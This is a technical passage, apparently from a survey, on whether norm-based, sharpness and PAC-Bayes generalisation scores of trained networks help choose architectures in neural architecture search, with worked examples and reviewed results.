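Most later studies of capacity compute a score on a trained network and check whether it predicts the generalisation gap. The formulas below follow Jiang and colleagues. W_i⁰ and W_i are the weights of layer i before and after training. For a convolutional layer, k_i is the filter width and c_i is the number of output channels.

| Score | Formula | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
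| Parameter count | Σ k_i² c_{i−1} (c_i + 1) | Architecture |
| VC dimension (upper limit) | Roughly depth × parameter count × logarithmic factors | Architecture |
| Squared Frobenius norm | Σ ‖W_i‖_F² | Final weights |
| Distance from initialisation | Σ ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F² | Starting and final weights |
| Product of spectral norms | Π ‖W_i‖₂² | Final weights |
| Path norm | Sum of the outputs for an all-ones input, after squaring every weight | Final weights and connections |
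| Inverse margin | 1/γ² | Outputs on the training examples |

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The exact value is hard to find for a neural network, so Jiang and colleagues used a proven upper limit. The error bound calculated from this limit is useless as a guarantee, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and the bound is more than a million even for the smallest network in their study, trained on 50,000 images. The bound could still rank networks correctly, but like the parameter count, it has the same value however a network was trained.

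The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that a layer can stretch any input, so the product over all layers limits how much the network can magnify a small change in its input. The full spectral bound in the study multiplies this product by Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂², divides it by γ², and includes some factors for the size of the network. The heavy-tailed exponent α also comes from a layer's eigenvalues, but it describes their distribution, while the spectral norm depends only on the largest one.

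γ is the tenth percentile of the training examples' margins, so 90% of the examples have a larger margin. Jiang and colleagues preferred it to the minimum, which a single outlier can determine. The margin here is a difference between the network's outputs, whereas some other scores measure how far an input must move to be classified differently.

Normalisation layers can cancel the scale of the weights before them, so Jiang and colleagues merged each normalisation layer into the preceding convolution before computing any score.

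### Rescaling a small network

Some of these scores can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁) − 4 × max(0, x₂)

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. The sign of the output decides the class. As matrices, the two layers are

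W₁ = [2 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [3 −4]

The spectral norm of W₁ is 2, its largest diagonal entry, and that of W₂ is √(9 + 16) = 5. The product of their squares is 4 × 25 = 100. For the path norm, only two paths from input to output have nonzero weights. They contribute 2² × 3² = 36 and 1² × 4² = 16, for a total of 52.

Now rescale the weights in three ways.

| Change | Output for input (1, 1) | Squared Frobenius norm | Spectral product | Path norm |
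|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 | 100 | 52 |
| Multiply W₁ by 10 and divide W₂ by 10 | 2 | 500.25 | 100 | 52 |
| Multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10 | 2 | 417.09 | 6,436 | 52 |
| Multiply W₂ by 10 | 20 | 2,505 | 10,000 | 5,200 |

The first two changes leave every output the same, because a ReLU passes on a factor of 10 unchanged and the next layer divides it out. Rescaling whole layers changes only the Frobenius norm. Rescaling a single hidden unit changes the Frobenius norm too, and it multiplies the spectral product by 64, because the first layer's spectral norm rises to 20 while the second layer's barely falls. The path norm stays the same under both changes because the factors cancel along every path.

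The last change multiplies every output by 10. The network still assigns each input to the same class as before, but its path norm is 100 times larger. Its margin γ is 10 times larger, so dividing the path norm by γ² cancels the increase. This is one reason researchers often combine norms with margins.

### Results for depth and width

The table gives Jiang and colleagues' ψ, the average Kendall's tau between a measure and the generalisation gap when only depth or only width varies. A positive value means that networks with lower scores on the measure tended to have smaller gaps, as theory predicts.

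| Score | ψ for depth | ψ for width |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that deeper and wider is better | 0.909 | 0.171 |
| Parameter count | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| VC dimension (upper limit) | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 0.330 | −0.170 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.526 | −0.166 |
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.240 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.909 | −0.218 |
| Product of spectral norms, adjusted for depth | 0.909 | −0.218 |
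| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 |
| Inverse margin | 0.758 | 0.125 |

Larger networks generally had smaller generalisation gaps, so penalising parameter count would have favoured networks with larger gaps. Because all the networks had nearly the same training loss, the favoured networks would usually have had higher test error too. These results also count against AdaNet's assumption that deeper layers deserve a larger penalty, at least for convolutional networks trained on images. The AdaNet experiments used small, fully connected networks, and tuning on validation data could have reduced the penalty if it did harm.

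The spectral product has a similar problem with depth, because it grows with every layer whose norm is above 1. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the squared product would be about 16,000 for the shallowest networks in the study, which had 7 layers, and about 10^15 for the deepest, which had 25. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried another version:

d × (Π ‖W_i‖₂²)^(1/d)

where d is the number of layers. This is the sum of the squared norms after rescaling the layers to make their norms equal. It reversed the result for depth, from −0.909 to 0.909. (The average layer's norm must have fallen quickly enough in deeper networks to outweigh the larger d.) The result for width stayed at exactly −0.218, because taking the same root of every score doesn't change the order of networks of equal depth. Products of Frobenius norms behaved in the same way, going from −0.909 to 0.913 for depth and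 staying at −0.101 for width.

A measure can therefore do well on depth because of how its formula handles the number of layers. Someone who tries both versions of the formula and keeps the better one has used the measured gaps to choose it, and that version might be wrong for a different kind of network.

The inverse margin's correlation with the generalisation gap is positive in Jiang and colleagues' main results but negative in their full listing. The positive sign is probably right. On SVHN, the median margin itself had a ψ of −0.931 for depth, so deeper networks tended to have both larger margins and smaller gaps.

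The path norm was the only norm in the table with a positive value for both depth and width. *The φ Curve* (2025) also favours it, after comparing four norms with the test loss of two-layer networks of different sizes. But the path norm was only slightly better than the rule that deeper and wider networks are better. It ordered about 96.7% of pairs correctly when depth varied, against 95.5% for the rule, and 58.9% against 58.6% when width varied. Across five repetitions, its value for width had a standard deviation of 0.018, more than twice its lead of 0.007. The lead for depth was small but held up in the repetitions, with an average value of 0.930 for the path norm and 0.907 for the rule.

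On SVHN, the rule ordered every comparison of depth correctly, so no score could have improved on it, and the path norm had a ψ of 0.985. The path norm did better than the rule when Jiang and colleagues stopped training earlier, at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Its ψ for depth was then 0.816 against the rule's 0.752, which means it ordered about 91% of pairs correctly and the rule about 88%.

Most of the path norm's information about the gap came from its relationship with depth. On the 0-to-1 scale of mutual information described earlier, the path norm scored 0.103 when no settings were known, but only 0.032 once the depths of both networks were known.

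A person running a search knows each candidate's depth and width before training it, but can compute its path norm only afterwards. This study therefore gives little reason to compute any of these scores when choosing a network's size. Always picking the largest network available can't work indefinitely, so a score that showed when extra size had stopped helping would be valuable. But the study included only three depths and three widths, and larger networks were usually better within that range.

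### Trained weights on NATS-Bench

A more direct test for architecture search is to compute the scores for networks in a tabular benchmark. Jaegerman and colleagues did this with the trained weights from NATS-Bench, using scores that work on one layer at a time and then averaging or combining them over the network. Two were the spectral and Frobenius norms, with an adjustment for depth like the one above. The third was effective rank:

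effective rank = −Σ p_k log p_k

where the p_k are the layer's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions, divided by their sum. The score is highest when the layer stretches all directions equally. The last, stable quality, is higher when a layer makes use of many directions and isn't far more sensitive in some of them than in others.

In the size space, where only the widths of five layers vary, several scores had Spearman correlations of around 0.9 or higher with test accuracy and with the gap. In the topology space, where the operations vary, no correlation exceeded 0.5, and many of the scores that did best in the size space were among the worst. Jaegerman and colleagues concluded that the scores were of little use for comparing topologies because they depend too much on the types of layer in a network.

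The correlation of 0.9 in the size space doesn't show that the trained weights contained anything useful beyond their number, because larger networks there tend to be more accurate and some of the scores tend to rise with width whatever the network has learned. Effective rank, for instance, can't exceed log n for a layer with n singular values, so its maximum is about 2.1 for a layer with 8 and about 4.2 for a layer with 64. The Frobenius norm adds up more squared weights in a wider layer. Jaegerman and colleagues compared the four scores with one another but not with the parameter count, which is the usual baseline for scores computed on untrained networks.

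In the topology space, each of the six connections in a cell is one of two kinds of convolution, an average pooling operation, a copy of its input or nothing, and only the convolutions have weights. If three particular connections are fixed as convolutions, the other three can be filled with the options that have no weights in 3³ = 27 ways, and all 27 cells have weight matrices of the same shapes. A score computed from each matrix separately can distinguish these cells only by how the other operations affected the training of the convolutions. The path norm follows the connections through the whole network and might do better, but Jaegerman and colleagues left it out because it doesn't give a separate value for each layer.

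A second difficulty is that the networks in this space differ in how well they learn their training data, so a norm that predicts the gap may not predict test error. According to *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021), training accuracy correlates strongly with test accuracy in NAS-Bench-201, which has the same cells. The paper uses this to explain why its scores, which measure how easily a network can be trained and how complex a function it can represent, find good architectures without predicting the gap.

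The scores also changed during training. Patterns in the correlations after 12 epochs had disappeared by the end, and only the correlations with test accuracy in the size space were consistent across the three datasets. Jaegerman and colleagues tried to remove noise left over from the random starting weights by keeping only a low-rank part of each matrix. This helped only in some cases, such as stable quality in the topology space.

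Widths varied much less in the 6,720 networks that Jaegerman and colleagues trained themselves, where each of five blocks had either 40 or 48 channels. Among these networks, effective rank and stable quality had the highest correlations, some close to 1. The spectral and Frobenius norms did consistently worse, particularly on CIFAR-10. When they followed a single 34-layer network through training, the two norms began to track its accuracy only around epoch 60, compared with about epoch 10 for effective rank and stable quality. This suggests that norms are a poor choice for a search that stops training early. But the 6,720 networks differed so little in width that the correlations probably reflect training settings more than architecture.

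### The path norm under different training settings

The path norm had the best results for depth and width in Jiang and colleagues' study, and rescaling hidden units doesn't affect it, but it is very sensitive to how a network is trained. In the ResNet-50 example from Zhang and Louis's audit, switching from SGD to Adam cut the path norm about a million-fold on the smallest training sets. Keeping Adam and lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back to between 100,000 and a million, again with little effect on test error.

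The choice of optimiser and learning rate could even change the direction of a trend. With SGD, the path norm fell steadily as the training set grew from 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it both fell and rose. Zhang and Louis also trained on 10,000 pictures with a growing share of wrong labels, which makes the task harder and should raise a measure of complexity. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as they added wrong labels. At 0.1, it was close to zero and rose.

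One possible cause is that training can keep enlarging a network's outputs after the network classifies every training example correctly. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam does this more than SGD. The last row of the small example above shows how larger outputs inflate the path norm without changing any prediction. Dividing by the squared margin should correct for this, but it helped only slightly in their audit. Between networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, the path norm typically differed by a factor of 2.9, or 2.6 after this division. The inverse margin alone typically differed by a factor of only 1.2.

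These factors are far smaller than the million-fold change between optimisers. The audit stopped training when a network first reached 100% training accuracy or a loss of 0.01, whereas the runs with the largest changes had no early stopping. The factors also varied with the architecture. The path norm typically differed by a factor of 4.8 for ResNet-50 on the clothing pictures, but by only 1.3 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues also used Network-in-Network models on CIFAR-10 and stopped at a loss of 0.01, so they tested the path norm under conditions where it happens to be fairly stable.

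Anyone using the path norm in a search should therefore train every candidate with the same optimiser and learning rate and stop at the same training loss. A shared learning rate can put some candidates at a disadvantage, because different architectures often need different learning rates to do well. But if the search tunes the learning rate for each candidate, the ranking by path norm may reflect the learning rates instead of the architectures.

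## Sharpness and PAC-Bayes scores

Sharpness measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to fit the training data. A network is in a sharp minimum of the training loss if changing its weights slightly makes it misclassify many training examples, and in a flat minimum if its weights can change a lot with little effect. New examples differ a little from the training examples, and a small change in a layer's input can have the same effect as a small change in its weights. A network in a flat minimum should therefore classify new examples more accurately. PAC-Bayes scores come from learning theory, but in practice they measure much the same thing as sharpness.

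### Worst-case and average sharpness

Suppose a researcher adds a change u to a network's trained weights w. The change can be the most harmful one of a given size, or it can be random. Jiang and colleagues tried both:

worst-case sharpness = 1/r², where r is the largest number for which the training error stays within 0.1 under every change with all |u_i| ≤ r

average sharpness = 1/σ², where σ is the largest number for which the average training error stays within 0.1 when each u_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

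Their networks started with a training error near zero, so r and σ measure how far the weights can move before the network misclassifies one in ten training images.

Other definitions use the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for small changes

loss(w + u) ≈ loss(w) + ½ uᵀHu

The eigenvalues of the Hessian H give the curvature of the loss in different directions. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights raises the loss by about (σ²/2) × trace(H) on average, where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. The most harmful change of length ρ raises it by about (ρ²/2) × λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so researchers usually estimate the trace by multiplying H by random vectors v and averaging vᵀHv.

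The top eigenvalue and Jiang and colleagues' worst-case sharpness can give conflicting results. Their r limits the change in each weight separately, so if each of a million weights moves by 0.01, the total change has a Euclidean length of 10. The quadratic approximation may be poor that far from the minimum.

### From a PAC-Bayes bound to a score

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average test error of a network whose weights are random. It requires two distributions over the weights. The researcher must choose the prior P before seeing the training data, but can choose the posterior Q afterwards. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

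average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ]

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ for both distributions. They centred Q on the trained weights w and P on a reference point w₀, which gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

Sampling from Q is the same as adding noise to the trained weights, so the training error under Q is the quantity that defines average sharpness. A larger σ shrinks the KL term but raises the training error. Jiang and colleagues chose the largest σ that kept this error within 0.1. Strictly, the prior can't depend on a σ found after training. They therefore searched fewer than 20,000 values fixed in advance and added log(20,000), or about 10, to the bound. After some rounding up, the part under the square root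 becomes

( ‖w − w₀‖²/(4σ²) + log(m/δ) + 10 ) / (m − 1)

The first term of the bound is now about 0.1 for every network, and m and δ are the same for all of them, so only ‖w − w₀‖²/σ² varies. With w₀ = 0, this is the squared ratio of the weight norm to the tolerated noise. Jiang and colleagues called it the original PAC-Bayes score, where "original" refers to the origin.

The bound itself is often too loose to be a useful guarantee. If a network has a squared norm of 1,000, tolerates noise of 0.05 and is trained on 50,000 examples, the bound's square-root term is about 1.41, so the bound guarantees only that the test error is below 151%. Also optimising the posterior can give a much tighter bound, but Jiang and colleagues had too many networks to do this for each one.

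They also derived a worst-case version. The largest of ω Gaussian values is very likely to be below σ√(2 log(2ω/δ)), so they could replace σ with r, which adds a logarithmic factor. The resulting score is proportional to ‖w‖² log(2ω)/r². It ranked the networks better than the average version did, even though its bound is looser.

### Searching for the largest perturbation

To find σ, Jiang and colleagues repeatedly halved an interval. At each step they added several random draws of noise to the weights, estimated the training accuracy on random batches and averaged the results. If accuracy had fallen by more than 0.1, they tried less noise, and otherwise they tried more. With made-up error rates and a starting interval of 0 to 0.16, the search might go like this:

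| Step | Noise σ | Average training error | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 62% | Less noise |
| 2 | 0.04 | 21% | Less noise |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3% | More noise |
| 4 | 0.03 | 8% | More noise |
| 5 | 0.035 | 13% | Less noise |
| 6 | 0.0325 | 10% | Stop |

The average sharpness is then 1/0.0325², or about 947. The method assumes that more noise always does more damage, which held for almost all the networks in the study.

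Worst-case sharpness needs a second search inside each step, because random noise rarely finds the most harmful change. For a given r, the procedure is:

1. Add a small random change to the weights. Without it, the gradient at a trained network is too weak to follow.
2. Move the weights in the direction that increases the cross-entropy on a random batch. The error rate can't play this role because it has no useful gradient.
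3. Pull the weights back whenever they leave the permitted range.
4. After a fixed number of moves, measure the training accuracy.
5. Repeat from several random starts and keep the lowest accuracy.

The outer search then raises or lowers r as before. Gradient steps may miss the worst change, in which case the search overestimates r and makes the network look flatter than it is.

A fixed amount of noise affects small weights more than large ones. Noise of 0.03 barely alters a weight of 2 but can easily reverse the sign of a weight of 0.01. The magnitude-aware version therefore scales each change to the weight:

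worst case: |u_i| ≤ r′|w_i| + 0.001

average: u_i has variance σ′²w_i² + 0.001²

The searches are otherwise the same, and the scores are 1/r′² and 1/σ′². An r′ of 0.2 means every weight can change by about 20% in the most harmful direction before the training error reaches 10%. The constant 0.001 allows weights at or near zero to change too.

Before any of these searches, Jiang and colleagues folded each batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it. Such a layer subtracts a stored mean μ from its input, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift b. If the convolution multiplies its input by W, the two together compute

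g(Wx − μ)/s + b = (gW/s)x + (b − gμ/s)

so a single convolution with weight gW/s and a new shift can replace both. Take W = 3, μ = 6, s = 2, g = 0.5 and b = 1. The folded layer computes 0.75x − 0.5. If W were 30, the stored mean and standard deviation would be 60 and 20, and the folded layer would be the same. Without folding, the network with the larger weight could withstand ten times as much noise in W and would look 100 times flatter.

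### How well sharpness ranks depth and width

As before, ψ compares networks that differ only in depth or only in width, and Ψ is the average of ψ over all seven hyperparameters. Positive values mean that flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps.

| Score | ψ for depth | ψ for width | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that deeper and wider is better | 0.909 | 0.171 | – |
| Average sharpness, 1/σ² | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.346 |
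| Original PAC-Bayes score, from ‖w‖²/σ² | 0.546 | −0.086 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness, 1/r² | 0.776 | 0.263 | 0.406 |
| Worst-case sharpness with weight norm | 0.816 | 0.185 | 0.398 |
| Magnitude-aware average sharpness, 1/σ′² | 0.896 | 0.195 | 0.315 |
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, 1/r′² | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.516 |

The original PAC-Bayes score was a poor guide to choosing network size. It ordered about 77% of pairs correctly when depth varied but 46% when width varied, which is slightly worse than guessing. Centring the prior on the starting weights instead of zero didn't fix the problem with width, as the rank correlation was 0.644 for depth and −0.142 for width.

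Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness did better, though it was still worse than the rule of thumb on depth, with about 91% of pairs correct against 95.5%. It beat the rule on width, with 63.5% against 58.6%. The lead on width held when Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment. Over five runs, sharpness averaged 0.242 and the rule 0.149, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02. On SVHN, the width values were 0.268 for sharpness and 0.048 for the rule. These width results are some of the best evidence that a score computed from trained weights contains information about architecture that a count of layers and channels does not.

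The advantage depends on how long the networks train. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the same score had a ψ of 0.643 for depth and 0.007 for width, below the rule's 0.752 and 0.039. A search that stops training early to save computation would therefore lose the one clear benefit of computing sharpness. The result for width may also not hold more generally, since none of the 24 scores in the stricter test by Dziugaite and colleagues reliably predicted the effect of changing width.

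Jiang and colleagues also derived full error bounds from the magnitude-aware perturbations, and the worst-case bound ranked networks very badly. Its ψ was −0.909 for depth and −0.171 for width, the same as for the parameter count. The bound contains a separate term for every weight, so its value probably depended mostly on the number of weights. r′ was a useful score by itself, although the bound meant to justify it was not.

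### Training settings behind the overall scores

Sharpness performed best overall in the study, but mainly because it tracked the effects of training settings. The path norm is included here for comparison.

| Hyperparameter | Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | Original PAC-Bayes score | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.252 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.076 | 0.270 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.049 |
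| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.564 | 0.338 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| Width | 0.269 | −0.086 | 0.178 |
| Average of all seven (Ψ) | 0.516 | 0.360 | 0.311 |
| Average of depth and width | 0.547 | 0.230 | 0.556 |

The five training settings account for about 70% of the total for magnitude-aware sharpness and 82% for the original PAC-Bayes score. The PAC-Bayes score beats the path norm on Ψ but does much worse on depth and width. The rule of thumb averages 0.540 on those two, and neither the path norm nor the best form of sharpness improves on it by more than 0.02.

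Sharpness plausibly responds so strongly to batch size and learning rate because small batches and high learning rates make the weight updates noisier, and noisy updates tend to knock the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss. These settings affect both the final network's sharpness and how well it generalises. An architecture search normally uses the same settings for all candidates, which removes the differences that sharpness is best at detecting.

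The mutual information results fit this explanation. On the scale from 0 to 1, magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.174 when no settings were known and 0.142 once the depths of both networks were known, a much smaller drop than the path norm's. Most of the information sharpness gave about the gap was therefore unrelated to depth, and the table suggests much of it concerned the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size.

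### Rescaling a network changes its sharpness

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. This became the standard objection to sharpness.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let f(x) = b × max(0, ax), with a single training example whose input and target are both 1 and with the loss ½(f(1) − 1)². Any positive a and b with ab = 1 give a loss of zero. At such a point the Hessian is

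H = [b² 1; 1 a²]

Its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0, so the trace and the top eigenvalue are both a² + b².

| a | b | Output for x = 1 | Trace and top eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.1 to both weights | Loss after increasing both weights by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.52 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 50.1 | 0.022 |

All three networks compute the same function, so they generalise equally well, but the trace differs by a factor of 5,000. The original PAC-Bayes score multiplies by the squared weight norm, which makes the problem worse because the norm rises while the tolerated noise falls.

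The last column shows why magnitude-aware sharpness avoids the problem. A 10% increase in both weights has the same effect however the network divides its scale between them. The constant 0.001 in the definition breaks this symmetry slightly, but only for very small weights.

Another reply is that training would not produce the lopsided networks. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, point out that the objection leaves out weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to a² + b². In the example, this penalty is 50 times as large for the second network as for the first, so training with weight decay would favour the balanced version. This reply works better for extreme cases than for moderate ones, because two architectures trained with the same weight decay may still end up with weights on different scales for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

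Removing the effect of rescaling doesn't make sharpness a good predictor, however. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several definitions of sharpness on modern networks, including adaptive sharpness, which adjusts for the scale of the weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) reports that adaptive sharpness had little or no correlation with generalisation on larger datasets and networks. Shoham and colleagues add that in some of the tests, networks with a larger top eigenvalue had smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

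Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks that shared an architecture, so their results don't directly show whether sharpness can help choose between architectures. But in Jiang and colleagues' study of small convolutional networks, sharpness did best when the networks differed in how they were trained. If it fails at that comparison on larger networks, any claim that it works for comparing architectures would need separate evidence.

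### Newer measures of sharpness

Several recent papers argue that researchers have been summarising the Hessian in the wrong way. The soft rank proposed by Shoham and colleagues counts the directions in which the loss is noticeably curved. If h_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and λ is the weight decay coefficient, then

soft rank = Σ h_i / (h_i + λ)

A direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1, and a direction with curvature far below λ adds almost 0. The Rényi sharpness of Zhang and colleagues measures how unevenly the curvature is spread instead. Let p_i be each eigenvalue divided by the trace. For an order q, which can be any positive number except 1,

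Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − q)) × log Σ p_i^q

The lowest possible value, which should indicate the best generalisation, occurs when all the eigenvalues are equal.

Four made-up sets of eigenvalues show how the measures differ, with λ = 0.1 and q = 0.5.

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Soft rank | Rényi sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 | 3.90 | −1.39 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 13 | 3.72 | −1.00 |
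| 15.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 16 | 15.97 | 1.27 | −0.14 |
| 400, 400, 400, 400 | 1,600 | 400 | 4.00 | −1.39 |

Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 has almost no effect on the soft rank and none on Rényi sharpness, so both measures are much less sensitive to scale than the trace. But they rank the first three rows in opposite orders. The soft rank predicts the smallest gap for the third set, while Rényi sharpness predicts the largest. This conflict is unavoidable when the trace is fixed, because spreading the curvature evenly maximises the soft rank and minimises Rényi sharpness. The two measures can still agree on networks that differ in total curvature. Both papers nevertheless report strong correlations with the gap, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of networks.

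The soft rank has the clearer link to the gap. Shoham and colleagues proved that if a network is calibrated, so that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, the expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. The proof also assumes that the weight decay is small and that the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with certain derivatives of its output. With a soft rank of 500 and 10,000 training examples, the gap would be about 0.05.

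Networks trained until they fit their data closely are usually overconfident. For these networks, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. This ratio can't be estimated from the training data. If a network assigns at least 99% probability to the correct class of every training example, the ratio on those examples is at most 0.02, but it can be very large on new examples, where the network makes some of its mistakes with high confidence. In their experiments, the soft rank became less reliable as overfitting increased. This is a problem for architecture search because most candidates fit the training data very well.

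Shoham and colleagues tested the soft rank on three small networks: a one-layer and a two-layer fully connected network, and a three-layer convolutional network. They trained the networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 examples, and also varied the weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They used the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian, which is closely related but harder to estimate.

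| Measure | Kendall's tau with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Soft rank, layer-by-layer approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The soft rank clearly beat the older measures on these networks. However, the value of 0.84 was calculated across architectures, datasets and training-set sizes together, and the last two strongly affect the gap. If the gaps on the three datasets didn't overlap, a score that identified only the dataset would have a tau of about 0.67. So although the experiment included more than one architecture, it doesn't show that the soft rank can choose between architectures for a given dataset. The comparison also left out the parameter count.

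Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi sharpness only by comparing networks of the same architecture. They trained ResNets with 18 and 34 layers and a small vision transformer, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. Rényi sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the trace, the weight norm and several other scores, including a PAC-Bayes flatness measure. But they reported the correlation for whichever order q made it highest, and finding that order requires knowing the gaps. They also suggest choosing q from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, about 0.5 if the eigenvalues form several clusters and about 1.5 otherwise. This advice agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%), so a user might be able to choose q without held-out data.

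Comparing architectures by Rényi sharpness would raise other problems. Zhang and colleagues compute it for one layer at a time, and two architectures may not have corresponding layers. The lowest possible value for a layer with n weights is −log n, so wider layers can reach lower values whatever they have learned. The proof that rescaling does not affect the score covers only rescaling of whole layers. Rescaling a single hidden unit changes only some of a layer's curvature, so it can change the score.

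The third new measure gives up on the full network. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, consider only the final classifier of a convolutional network that averages each feature over the image just before classification. If φ is the vector of averaged features for an image, k_t the classifier's weights for class t and p_t the predicted probability of that class, then

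flatness measure = average over images of ( Σ_t ‖k_t‖² p_t(1 − p_t) ) × ‖φ‖²

Lower values mean a flatter minimum. Multiplying the features by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights by 10 leaves the measure unchanged. For a batch of 150 inputs and 140 filters, computing it took 0.023 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for automatic differentiation and 3.3 seconds for an estimate with random vectors. Training takes far longer than any of these calculations, so the time saved in a search is minor.

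Each correlation that Taleghani and colleagues report comes from networks with a single architecture, although they describe one of their experiments as a validation across architectures. The networks were all trained on CIFAR-10, with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Spearman's rho between the measure and the generalisation gap was 0.762 for 84 versions of ResNet-18, 0.443 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.118 for VGG-16. The measure works for some architectures and not for others, so it is risky to use for comparing them.

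In their test of data augmentation, they trained 20 networks under each of four conditions. Within every condition, flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps, with a rho between 0.58 and 0.73, but this did not hold between conditions. Networks trained without augmentation were the flattest, with an average flatness measure of 2.51, yet had the largest gap, 0.265. Those trained on blended pairs of images were the least flat, with an average of 5.04, but had a gap of only 0.194. Choosing the condition with the flattest networks would have meant choosing the least accurate ones, which classified 73.5% of test images correctly, against 81% to 82% for the others. Augmentation isn't part of the architecture, but the same reversal could occur between groups of architectures.

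Taleghani and colleagues also tried using their measure to decide when to stop training, which normally requires validation data. In 40 runs, stopping when the validation loss stopped improving took 40 epochs on average and gave a test accuracy of 79.7%. They also tried stopping once the flatness measure had settled, but it never settled within the limit of 100 epochs. Those runs trained for the full 100 epochs and reached 81.6%, so the gain came from longer training.

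### The same score for different datasets

The original PAC-Bayes score is fairly stable under changes in training, but it can also fail to distinguish between datasets. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, keeping the architecture and training settings fixed while increasing the number of training examples. The test errors differed clearly, falling fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, but the scores were nearly identical on all three datasets. Switching from Adam to SGD raised the scores slightly but did not separate the datasets.

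Related PAC-Bayes scores also tend to stay about the same when some of the training labels are wrong, even though wrong labels make the task much harder. A PAC-Bayes bound based on the functions a network computes, rather than on its weights, did rank the three datasets correctly.

A search on a single dataset doesn't compare datasets, so this insensitivity to the dataset doesn't necessarily make its ranking of architectures wrong. But the best architecture for handwritten digits may not be the best for photographs. If each architecture's score hardly changes with the dataset, a search using that score will tend to choose the same architecture for both. Zhang and Louis demonstrated the insensitivity with ResNet-50 and did not test whether the ranking of several architectures also stays the same.

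## Flatness as a search criterion

Several groups have built flatness into the architecture search itself, and they use the word in two senses. Flatness in weight space, which sharpness scores measure, means that the loss barely rises when the weights of a fixed architecture change. Flatness in architecture space means that an architecture performs about as well after small edits, such as replacing a convolution with a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.

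Most of these methods measure flatness on validation data, so they still need held-out examples. Their experiments do give some idea of how much flatness adds to validation accuracy as a search criterion.

### Supernets and differentiable search

Many searches avoid training every candidate separately by using a supernet, a single network that contains all the candidates and supplies their weights. In one common version, each training step updates only the weights used by one randomly chosen candidate. The search can then evaluate thousands of candidates without further training, and only the winner needs training from scratch. However, rankings based on the shared weights are often inaccurate.

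Differentiable architecture search (DARTS), which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2019, uses a supernet that runs all the candidate operations on each connection and mixes their outputs:

output = Σ p_o × o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

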